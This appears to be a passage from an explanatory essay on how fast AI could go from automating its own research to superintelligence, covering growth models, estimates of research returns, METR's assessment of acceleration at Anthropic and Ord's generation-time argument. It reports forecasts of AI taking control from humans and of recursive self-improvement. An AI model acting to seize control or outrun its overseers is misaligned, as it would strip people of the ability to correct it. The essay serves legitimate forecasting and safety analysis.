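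*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* concludes that AI systems might plausibly become major or even dominant actors within days or weeks. This is a claim about what is possible, and it concerns influence over the world, not a particular level of intelligence. The claim that AI will go from human level to superintelligence in less than a day is the limiting case of the argument for hyperbolic takeoff, and nobody appears to defend it as a forecast.

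In most recent forecasts, a fast takeoff takes from months to a couple of years. In an online debate with Yudkowsky some years ago, Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training AI from human feedback, said he expected software efficiency to double about once a year while humans did the research, and about every six months once AI did most of it. He expected roughly hyperbolic growth from then on. With a next doubling of six months, such growth would reach infinity in one year if p is 2, and in a little over two years if p is 1.39.

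His concern has since become much more urgent. In lectures published as Christiano (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he said there was a high risk of AI taking control from humans within three years, and a meaningful risk within six to twelve months. In a November 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) also reports his view that ten years of AI progress could happen in one. These are mostly forecasts of when something will happen, not of how long a takeoff will last. Superintelligence could arrive next year after a takeoff of ten months or of ten days. Ten years of progress in one year is a tenfold speed-up, so a doubling that now takes 4.5 months would take about two weeks.

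Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. He expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field soon afterwards, by 2030 but plausibly as early as 2027. That is a lower bar than outperforming large groups of experts, so his takeoff ends sooner than the one Genewein and colleagues define. According to the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organisation METR thinks the gap between automated AI research and uncontrollably powerful superintelligence might be a year or less.

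80,000 Hours divides the people who have thought most about the question into two groups. Those who expect a faster takeoff, typically with backgrounds in mathematics, philosophy, physics or computer science, predict an intelligence explosion over 3 to 12 months, driven by better algorithms. Those who expect a slower one, typically economists, predict acceleration over 5 to 20 years, driven mainly by the production of chips and robots. Both ranges are far longer than a day. In March 2025, Tom Davidson of Forethought thought the most likely outcome was three years of AI progress in one year, with ten years' worth also possible. 80,000 Hours also cites a survey in which AI experts gave a 10% chance that AI would become vastly more capable than humans within two years of AGI, a figure the article's author considers too low.

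## Whether better AI speeds up research enough to sustain the loop

A takeoff that lasts months rather than decades usually requires AI progress to keep accelerating after AI takes over the research. Better AI supplies more research labour, but researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, so each further improvement takes more work than the last.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate the balance with a toy model. One AI researcher runs on a fixed stock of chips and writes one paper a month. The first two papers double software efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last. The two researchers need three months to write the next six papers, and the four who follow need four and a half months to write the next 18. Progress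 slows because the work triples each time while the workforce only doubles.

Suppose each doubling takes only 50% more papers than the last. The second doubling needs three papers and takes a month and a half, the third takes about five weeks, and the model reaches infinity after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both versions, but progress accelerates in the second because the work needed for each doubling grows more slowly than the workforce.

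### Both forces in one equation

Jones's model of research includes the same two forces. In it, progress is proportional to L^λ·A^(1−β), where L is the number of researchers and A is software efficiency. Jones kept λ at or below 1 because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work and lose time coordinating. The parameter β is above zero because ideas get harder to find.

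With a fixed number of researchers, the growing difficulty would slow progress down. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* recounts Jones's view that human technology escaped this slowdown because it also allowed the population to grow exponentially, and the larger population drove further progress. The link between technology and the number of researchers is much more direct for AI, since doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run.

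Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5. Each time software efficiency doubles, the larger workforce does 2^0.6, or about 1.52, times as much effective research, but each further 1% gain requires 2^0.5, or about 1.41, times as much research, so the growth rate rises by about 7%. Here p = 1 + λ − β = 1.1 and r = λ/β = 1.2. p exceeds 1 exactly when r does, because p − 1 = β·(r − 1).

Researchers usually estimate r because λ and β are hard to estimate separately from historical data. Suppose the number of researchers has grown at a steady rate for a long time. Software efficiency can also grow steadily only if the extra researchers exactly offset the extra difficulty, which happens when efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as the number of researchers. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of the number of researchers therefore gives r. It doesn't give p, and takeoffs with the same r can be quite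 different.

| λ | β | r | p | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time to infinity if the first doubling takes a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 1.05 | 3% shorter | 29 months |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 7% shorter | 15 months |
| 1 | 0.83 | 1.2 | 1.17 | 11% shorter | 9 months |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 1.4 | 24% shorter | 4 months |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 11% longer | Never |

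An r of 1.2 is enough to keep the loop accelerating, but it gives little support for a dramatic last day. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, software efficiency must grow by more than 26 orders of magnitude before only one day remains.

The table also casts some doubt on the exponent of 1.39 derived from Chan and colleagues. Their central value for λ is 1.40, which is above Jones's maximum. It implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. If λ were 1 and r stayed at about 1.39, the exponent p would be 1.28. Each doubling would then take 18% less time than the last, instead of 24%.

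### What past research suggests about r

To estimate r, Eth and Davidson looked for fields with data on both software progress and the growth of research effort. They relied mostly on work by the research group Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 | Covers the cost of training systems, not of running them |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | 1.6 | Covers the amount of data needed, not the amount of compute |
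| Computer chess | 0.8 | The programs did not use deep learning, the basis of modern AI |
| Linear programming (optimisation under linear constraints) | 1.1 | Mostly does without deep learning |
| Boolean satisfiability (finding values that make a logical formula true) | 3.5 | Mostly does without deep learning |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 | Uses rough stand-ins for research effort |

The image recognition estimate is the most useful of these. Between 2012 and 2022, the compute needed to train a system to a given standard halved about every nine months. Epoch measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers on both computer vision and deep learning. Its median estimate for r was 1.4, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4. If r is treated as a simple ratio of growth rates, the median implies that the number of researchers doubled roughly every 13 months.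 Eth and Davidson warn that the true uncertainty is larger because the number of researchers may be a poor measure of effort. For example, their average quality could have changed.

The estimate for algorithms in general is much rougher. Among many families of algorithms, the median improvement on problems with very large datasets was 28% a year. American programming jobs grew about 12-fold between 1970 and 2014, and computer science degrees grew 20- to 25-fold, so research effort might have grown by around 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an estimate of 4. But a typical figure is a poor guide to any particular algorithm, because nearly half of the families barely improved, while about a quarter doubled in efficiency in less than a year.

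The estimate of r has the least support for large language models, the type of AI most likely to automate AI research. Eth and Davidson had only a preliminary internal analysis from Epoch, which suggested a value at least as high as the one for image recognition. They had better data on efficiency. One study found that language models' training efficiency doubled about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. An informal analysis found that the cost of running a model of given ability had halved every 3.6 months since late 2021, but cheaper hardware and lower profit margins explain some of that fall. Eth and Davidson settled on a doubling time of about six months for both training and running efficiency.

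Even perfect data on research effort would leave r uncertain. If effort had doubled once a year, the interval of 5 to 14 months would put r between 0.86 and 2.4.

### Adjusting for capability and compute

Eth and Davidson think these efficiency data miss two large sources of progress. One is work on a model after its main training, such as fine-tuning, better prompts and the programs that surround it. A single innovation of this kind often improves a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, at least on particular tasks. Anthropic informally estimated that such work was worth a threefold increase in training compute each year, about the same as the 2.8-fold gain from better training algorithms. Since the two kinds of gain multiply, counting both could double r.

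The other source is new abilities. When a model solves problems its predecessor couldn't, that improvement doesn't show up as a drop in the compute needed for old abilities. Eth and Davidson thought this might double r again. With both adjustments, their best guess for r was about 1 to 4.

They also use the adjustment for new abilities to address Ord's point that a model of efficiency describes a labour explosion, not an intelligence explosion. They count a gain in ability as one doubling of software if it raises research output as much as running twice as many copies would. The same equation can then cover both AI researchers that need less compute and ones that are smarter.

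This is a reasonable definition, but they admit that the unit is unclear until AI can do all the research, so nobody can check the factor of two yet. The definition also assumes that enough copies of a weaker system can always match a stronger one. If some discoveries are beyond the weaker system however many copies work on them, efficiency data could badly understate what smarter AI would do for research. The data could also overstate it, because a large rise in efficiency might add millions of researchers who all get stuck on the same problem.

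Eth and Davidson then lower their estimate of r to account for compute. All the historical data come from years when researchers had rapidly growing amounts of compute, which let them run more and larger experiments. Each new scale of computing also made some discoveries easy, because nobody had yet designed algorithms for it. A software intelligence explosion would take place on a fixed stock of chips, so some of that progress might not continue. More efficient software would offset part of the loss by reducing the compute each experiment needs. After this adjustment, their best guess for r was about 0.5 to 2.

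Their upward and downward adjustments largely cancel out. The final range is close to the 0.8 to 2.4 that Epoch found for image recognition, and the adjustments are judgements rounded to factors of two. On this evidence, r could easily be above or below 1. Eth and Davidson put the probability of a software intelligence explosion between 30% and 60%, assuming that AI can do all the research, the number of chips stays fixed and society doesn't intervene. They were reluctant to give a number, in case readers gave it too much weight.

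Takeoff speed varies enormously across the values of r that Eth and Davidson considered. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year, which is roughly the yearly pace of AI progress they estimated for 2025, including hardware growth. If r is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the curve reaches infinity 81 days after the start. These figures ignore duplicated effort, which would bring both cases closer to exponential growth. Eth and Davidson thought an explosion might well bring software doublings every few days or faster soon after full automation.

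### Technologies that improve one another

Growth could become explosive even if software does not pass the threshold on its own. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) models an economy with a technological feedback loop, in which research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive, and an economic one, in which higher output funds more research. In this model, growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if some of the sectors involved would slow down in isolation.

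A simplified case with two technologies shows how the threshold moves. (The numbers are illustrative and do not come from Davidson and colleagues.) Suppose r is 0.8 for software, so progress on a fixed stock of chips would slow down, and 5 for chips. Davidson had earlier estimated r at about 5 for the graphics chips used in AI between 2006 and 2022, although the method credits research with gains that came partly from manufacturing experience and larger factories. Suppose also that AI has automated 5% of chip research, meaning that a 1% increase in AI labour raises the total research effort on chips by 0.05%.

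A 1% increase in AI labour then eventually produces software that is 0.8% more efficient and chips that are 0.25% better (5 × 0.05). Together these provide 1.05% more AI labour, slightly more than the original 1%. So the loop is explosive even though software research alone has an r below 1 and humans still do nearly all the work on chips.

The explosion can still take decades if the loop is only just above the threshold. Suppose that researchers never duplicate work, that software efficiency initially doubles every six months, and that chips already improve relative to software at the ratio towards which the loop tends. Growth then reaches infinity in about 66 years if AI has automated 5% of chip research, and in about 11 years if it has automated 10%.

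Davidson and colleagues get a faster result from a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, in which full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors produce a singularity within six years. They also find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if tasks are automated fast enough. Their result makes accelerating growth more plausible to people who doubt that software alone has an r above 1. It offers less support for a takeoff within a day, because a loop that depends on chips is limited by the time factories take to make them.

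### Whether r would stay high enough

The philosopher David Thorstad uses diminishing returns to argue against the idea of an intelligence explosion. Genewein and colleagues cite his 2024 work when they call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption. An explosion can begin if r is above 1 when AI takes over the research. But for doubling times to shrink from months to hours, r has to stay above 1 through many more doublings, while a growing workforce uses up the remaining ideas faster and faster.

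The wider economy gives this objection some support. Eth and Davidson note that research effort has grown exponentially for decades, while output per person has grown exponentially but more slowly. If output per person is a fair measure of what the research achieved, r for the economy is below 1. AI software's r could also turn out to be below 1, even if it hasn't been so far.

But rising difficulty doesn't by itself rule out an explosion, because Jones's equation already includes it. If r for chips is 5, for example, each halving of the cost of computing takes about 15% more research than the one before, and after 20 halvings the next one takes 16 times as much research as the first did. Yet if cheaper computing automatically supplied more researchers, those 20 halvings would also have multiplied the workforce about a millionfold, far more than enough to offset the added difficulty. To rule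 out an explosion, Thorstad's side needs evidence that research gets harder faster than the AI workforce grows. The economy-wide figures provide some, but most of the estimates for software weakly suggest the opposite.

Eth and Davidson agree that r must fall eventually. It would be zero at a fundamental limit, where no amount of research could improve the software further. They see no reason to expect this limit to lie just above the first AI systems that can replace human researchers, because humans are probably only the first species intelligent enough to do science, not the most intelligent possible. They also argue that an explosion is more likely if AI automates research soon, since r will have had less time to fall. In a later analysis for Forethought, Davidson and Houlden consider r, the initial speed-up from automation and the distance to the limits. They estimate a 60% chance that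 a software intelligence explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress at the current pace into one year.

Whether a takeoff could end within a day depends heavily on how quickly r falls. Suppose r starts at 1.4, the first doubling takes 30 days and nobody duplicates work. If r falls by 0.1 with each doubling, progress speeds up for only four doublings, and the shortest takes more than 17 days. If r falls by 0.01 with each doubling, progress speeds up for 40 doublings, a trillionfold gain in efficiency, and the shortest takes about eight hours.

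Past data cannot distinguish between these cases. The image recognition record covers about 13 doublings, over which the slower decline would change r by 0.13 and the faster one by 1.3. Both changes are smaller than the width of Epoch's range for r.

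## What has been measured inside AI companies

The estimates of r in the previous section come from years when people did nearly all AI research. AI now does a substantial part of it at the leading companies, so a strong feedback loop should be starting to show up in their records. A single fast year isn't enough to show one, because a strong loop would make the rate of progress keep rising.

Outsiders rarely see those records, and companies use some of their best models internally for months before releasing them, if they release them at all. The fullest account so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November.

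### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and staff numbers, internal surveys, and records of how much the company uses AI. But according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), they neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so the results depend on Anthropic's own test scores.

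METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI) into one number. A straight line on this index represents roughly exponential growth. Epoch's rule of thumb, which the futurist Ramez Naam cites, is that a five-point increase corresponds to a doubling in the length of tasks a model can complete. If the line becomes twice as steep, task length doubles in half the time.

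Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

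METR also drew on evidence other than the index. Most of the staff on the project concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. This conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, such as programming problems that a computer can grade. METR is less sure about tasks with vaguer goals, which include much of the work of deciding what to research.

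The comparison also depends on how fast Anthropic's models were improving before. The speed-up was only 1.4-fold when models from every developer were included, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR suggested that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. In the first case, part of the apparent doubling is an artefact.

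Much of the evidence for a lasting change comes from three models that Anthropic has not released. It finished training them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that the public models' scores alone could be explained by a single jump, with a model called Claude Mythos, and otherwise the old rate of improvement. Including the unreleased models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

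A single breakthrough would raise scores once without changing the rate of progress. A lasting improvement in how Anthropic does research would make scores rise faster, but still in a straight line. Only a line that keeps getting steeper would match a hyperbola. The unreleased models make a single jump less likely, but METR's figure of 1.9 compares the average rate before October 2025 with the average rate afterwards, so it can't distinguish a steeper line from a curve. METR says its estimate might be too low, partly because there are signs that some growth rates have recently risen further.

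### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, an estimate it reached partly by eliminating other causes. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic was using more compute than before, but it had also been adding compute throughout the earlier period. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up, but METR did not think they could explain why it lasted. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026.

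That guess is subjective, and Anthropic's researchers did not agree on a figure. One told METR that people used to skip some experiments because coding each idea took a day or two, but now they try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Staff said the gains came mainly from AI helping people, and METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. Researchers described early signs that it might do so soon.

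Employees' own estimates of their productivity gains are much higher. In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR gave these polls little weight. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the way it framed its questions, and cited research showing that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

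Even an accurate answer would be hard to convert into a pace of progress. If AI makes half of a researcher's job 12 times as fast and doesn't affect the other half, the whole job goes only about 1.8 times as fast. But a researcher who thinks mainly of the half that AI helps with could honestly report a twelvefold gain.

The amount of code is also an uncertain measure of progress. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors added eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021–2024. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) argued that this implies each researcher's output had more than doubled, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. He labelled this his own opinion, and others at METR disagree. In Jones's model, if λ is 0.5, doubling each researcher's output raises the pace of progress by only 41%, and doubling the pace takes four times the output.

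METR's 80% also combines gains from better AI with gains from paying to run more of it, and only the gains from better software count towards a software intelligence explosion. Patel reports that the heaviest 10% of AI users among OpenAI's researchers went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the beginning of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. (A coding agent is an AI system that writes and runs programs with little supervision.) Some of that increase may reflect better agents that are worth using more, but much of it could be extra compute.

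Outsiders cannot check how METR arrived at 80%. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from a report of about 100 pages, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the removed evidence included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could say when its findings depended on the missing material, and it concedes that the public must rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

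Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could provide "a roadmap for others to go faster". He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. Publishing everything might not settle that question, since METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to combine it.

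### Why Anthropic's own figures look different

Anthropic had given lower figures weeks earlier. Its public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. According to Brinsa, a private version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic said there that this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that an overall factor above two was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the document describing the model's tests and risks) put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, according to Mowshowitz.

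These figures are compatible with METR's. The August report covered models that existed in mid-July, whereas METR's estimate is for October and includes later models. METR's doubling also includes speedups from causes other than AI. In METR's central estimates, AI accounts for 80% of the increase, so AI alone has raised the pace to 1.8 times its earlier level, which is also slightly less than a doubling.

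Anthropic has committed to having stronger security and monitoring in place by the time AI doubles the pace of the company's research progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already reached that threshold. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has now reached it. The plausible range for the speedup is 1.3 to 3, so nobody can show whether it is above or below 2.

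Anthropic's best-known figure measures how people and AI divide the work, not how quickly it gets done. In September the company reported that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. Naam notes that Claude helped with or led more than 90% of the tasks but completed none autonomously. AI could lead a quarter of the projects and finish them no faster than people would. A good programming assistant could also double everyone's speed even if it led no projects.

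The share also can't keep growing as fast as it has. It rose at least 26-fold in six months, to 26%, and can rise less than fourfold more before it reaches 100%. Benjamin Todd extrapolates the trend to nearly full automation by the end of 2027. If he is right, AI will be doing nearly all of the research by then, and any further acceleration will have to come from AI getting better at it.

### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

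Naam argues that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point, and to reach superhuman ability in fields where a computer can check the answers, such as mathematics. But he doubts this will lead to runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough.

Some of his evidence comes from OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the company's models succeeded without human help only 86% of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes, and July was no better than the average.

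Benchmarks suggest that models can complete much longer tasks than those in OpenAI's records. METR had estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could complete 80% of coding tasks that take people three hours. Naam used Epoch's rule of thumb to extrapolate to about four hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra, or 16 and 44 times as long as the tasks in the records. He acknowledges that the two sets of tasks differ, but thinks the gap is too large for this difference to fully explain.

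The gap is a good reason not to treat benchmark results as a measure of automated research. The lack of measured improvement over seven months is weaker evidence that the models did not improve, because researchers may give better models harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the improvement. OpenAI's figures also describe work the models did without help. METR found that Anthropic's progress doubled mainly because AI was assisting people, which can happen even if the AI needs correcting every 15 minutes.

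Whether Naam's shortfall is likely to last depends on its cause. Economic models of the loop, including one that Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed for METR in July 2026, give a condition for feedback to be strong enough to sustain acceleration. If 1% more AI labour raises total research effort by s%, the resulting software improvements eventually provide (r × s)% more AI labour, as in the earlier example with chips. The loop sustains itself if r × s is at least 1.

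A loop five to ten times too weak has an r × s of 0.1 to 0.2. If r is 1, AI supplies the equivalent of 10% to 20% of the research effort, and r × s will rise to 1 as AI takes over the rest. If AI already supplied all the effort, s would be 1 and r would be 0.1 to 0.2, well below the 0.5 to 2 that Eth and Davidson thought plausible. A weak loop today is therefore poor evidence that the loop will stay weak. To rule out an explosion after full automation, Naam needs evidence that r itself is below 1.

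METR's figures allow a rough update of s, assuming that AI labour simply adds to human labour and that researchers never duplicate one another's work. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in pace, it supplies 0.8 of a total pace of 2, or 40%. With r at 1, the loop is then 2.5 times too weak to sustain itself. Over METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall speed-up, it is between about five times and a little under two times too weak. The November data therefore weaken Naam's estimate as a description of Anthropic in October, and also suggest that the loop was still too weak to sustain itself unless r is well above 1.

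These measurements provide much less evidence about r. METR saw no evidence of strong diminishing returns, or of bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. This makes an r far below 1 somewhat less likely. But the details are redacted, and METR changed its mind about several bottlenecks during the assessment as it received more information.

### Why one doubling does not imply another

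According to Epoch AI, AI progress sped up by 90% in April 2024, as measured by growth in the best score on its index. At about that time, developers began to build reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to rely more on reinforcement learning. Patel recalls that models could then barely solve any problems from a high-school mathematics competition, so they are unlikely to have caused the speed-up by doing the research themselves.

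Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola, to four measures of AI ability and judged each curve by how well it predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributed to reasoning models. The pace jumped in April 2024 and again in October 2025. If new training methods caused one jump and AI assistance caused most of the other, their timing is little help in predicting the next one, even though the two might look like the start of a hyperbola.

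If AI takes over all the research at a company, the rate of progress can also double immediately and then fall. Suppose the number of chips stays fixed after the doubling, so the AI workforce grows only as software improves. In Jones's model, with λ at 0.5, what then happens to the rate depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

| Doublings of software efficiency after the handover | Pace if β is 0.7 (r = 0.71) | Pace if β is 0.3 (r = 1.67) |
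|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times the old pace | 2 times the old pace |
| 1 | 1.7 times | 2.3 times |
| 3 | 1.3 times | 3 times |
| 5 | The old pace | 4 times |

The two companies look identical on the day of the handover, but after five more doublings one has lost the benefit of automation and the other is heading for a singularity. After only one doubling, data like METR's would not distinguish them, because METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes both 1.7 and 2.3.

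Anthropic has not reached the handover. While it is still automating its research, the pace can rise for months because AI is taking over more of the work, whether r is above or below 1. Evidence that the loop sustains itself would require the pace to rise while AI's share of the work and the compute it runs on stayed roughly constant. Even then, the curve might never reach infinity, as in Ord's example of monthly growth rates that rise from 10% to 20% to 30%.

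## How long each round of improvement takes

AI improves in rounds, because somebody has to test an idea, build it into a new system and put that system to work before research gets any faster. The equation behind the hyperbola leaves out this delay. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published in August 2026, Ord argues that the length of a round, called the generation time, determines whether growth can reach infinity at a finite date.

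Feedback between a microphone and its loudspeaker also builds in rounds. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back to the microphone, so the volume rises in steps of that length. People often can't hear such short steps, and a smooth curve describes the rise well enough. A smooth curve may give the wrong answer for AI, because a round of improvement can last months.

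### Infinitely many rounds in a finite time

Let Aₙ be the level of ability after n rounds, and Tₙ the length of the nth round. Ord proves that A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if two things are true:

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite total (the "Zeno condition")
- Aₙ eventually passes every finite level (the "boundlessness condition")

If the lengths of the rounds add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so A is still finite on that date. If A never gets past some level, it can't reach infinity, however quickly the rounds come. But if the lengths add up to a finite total and A has no upper limit, all the rounds finish within that total time, and A passes every level before it ends.

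Doing very well on one condition does not make up for failing the other. Ord illustrates this with two loops. Both start with A at 1 and have a first round of one month. In the first loop, the nth round takes 1/n months and multiplies A by 2^A. After four rounds, or just over two months, A is a number with 620 digits. Yet it never becomes infinite, because the total time the rounds take, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … months, grows without limit. In the second loop, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 months and adds only 1/n to A. This loop does reach infinity, after a little over eight years, although A is only about 70 halfway through that time.

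Ord's theorem shows that a singularity requires rounds that become arbitrarily short, which the continuous equation assumes. It doesn't show that a takeoff would be slow, because the loop without a singularity is the more alarming of the two.

### Why shrinking doubling times are not enough

A doubling time combines the length of a round with the size of the gain:

doubling time = Tₙ / log₂(Aₙ/Aₙ₋₁)

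It can therefore shrink towards zero even if the rounds never get shorter. Suppose every round takes a month and turns A into A + A².

| Months | A | Doubling time over the past month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | |
| 1 | 2 | 1 month |
| 2 | 6 | 0.63 months |
| 3 | 42 | 0.36 months |
| 4 | 1,806 | 0.18 months |
| 5 | 3.26 million | 0.09 months, or under three days |

After a year, or 12 monthly rounds, A has 834 digits and its doubling time is about half an hour. But A is still finite, as it will be after any number of rounds. Under the continuous version of the same rule, dA/dt = A², A reaches infinity at the end of the first month, when monthly rounds have only doubled it.

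The difference comes from compounding. A bank deposit that earns 100% a year doubles if the bank pays the interest once, at the end of the year. It grows 2.6-fold if the bank pays in ten instalments and 2.7-fold if it pays continuously. Under the A² rule, A doubles in a month with one round, grows 6.1-fold with ten smaller rounds, and becomes infinite with continuous compounding. Treating the rounds as continuous causes only a small error for ordinary exponential growth, but it creates the singularity for hyperbolic growth.

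### How long the rounds are now

If each round of improvement doubles ability, a thousandfold gain takes ten rounds, so each round can last at most 2.4 hours for the gain to happen within a day. If each round quadruples ability, five rounds are enough, and each can last up to 4.8 hours. A single round that improves ability a thousandfold could take the whole day.

When a round brings a large gain, measuring from late in the round can also make a takeoff appear to take only a day. Suppose a month-long training run produces a system a thousand times better than the one before it. The company's ability jumps on the day the new system starts work, so someone who started counting that morning would see a takeoff within a day. But the round took a month, and the next will too unless the new system can shorten it.

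Public data on how long a round takes is incomplete. Ord suggests that leading developers should have to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks a computer can check. Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which a model acquires most of its abilities. Pretraining a leading model took about three months in early 2025, according to Davidson's research note for Forethought, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he describes as rough.

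| What changes | Rough length of a round | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The programs around a model | Seconds | Ord's illustration, not a measurement |
| One experimental idea | A day or two to code by hand, less with AI | A researcher's account to METR |
| Fine-tuning, including reinforcement learning | Far less than pretraining, but getting longer | Eth and Davidson, early 2025 |
| The pretrained model | About three months | Forethought, early 2025 |
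| The whole system, from one leading model to the next | One to two years | Forethought, early 2025 |
| The machines that print chips | Decades | Ord's illustration, not a measurement |

Testing can add weeks. METR's assessment at Anthropic took eleven weeks, although it covered the pace of the company's research and not just one model.

The gap between releases doesn't reliably show generation time, because training runs can overlap. Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026, but each round may have taken longer than a month. If each round includes three months of pretraining, it takes at least 900 times as long as the 2.4 hours that a one-day takeoff would allow.

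### Whether training runs could become short enough

Eth and Davidson expect long training runs to delay a software intelligence explosion but not prevent it. They point out that developers can use more efficient algorithms to finish training sooner instead of to train a better model. If training became 30 times as efficient, a developer could cut a two-month run to a third of its length and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a more capable model.

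Suppose each run takes a fraction k of the time the previous one took. If the first takes two months, all the runs together take 2/(1 − k) months, which is 20 months if k is 0.9 and eight months if k is 0.75. Both values satisfy the Zeno condition. But the last day of that period begins only after about 61 runs if k is 0.9, when a run takes 2.4 hours, or after about 19 runs if k is 0.75, when a run takes six hours.

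Eth and Davidson also write, more loosely, that each run only needs to be somewhat faster than the last. This isn't quite right, because runs whose lengths shrink in the pattern 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on would together take forever. The runs have to shrink fast enough for their total time to be finite.

Rounds of improvement have so far been getting longer. Epoch AI found that training runs for notable models had lengthened by about 20% a year since 2010. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* gives a figure of about 40% a year for the largest models. On that trend, their training runs would last a full year around 2029, with a 90% confidence interval of 2026 to 2036.

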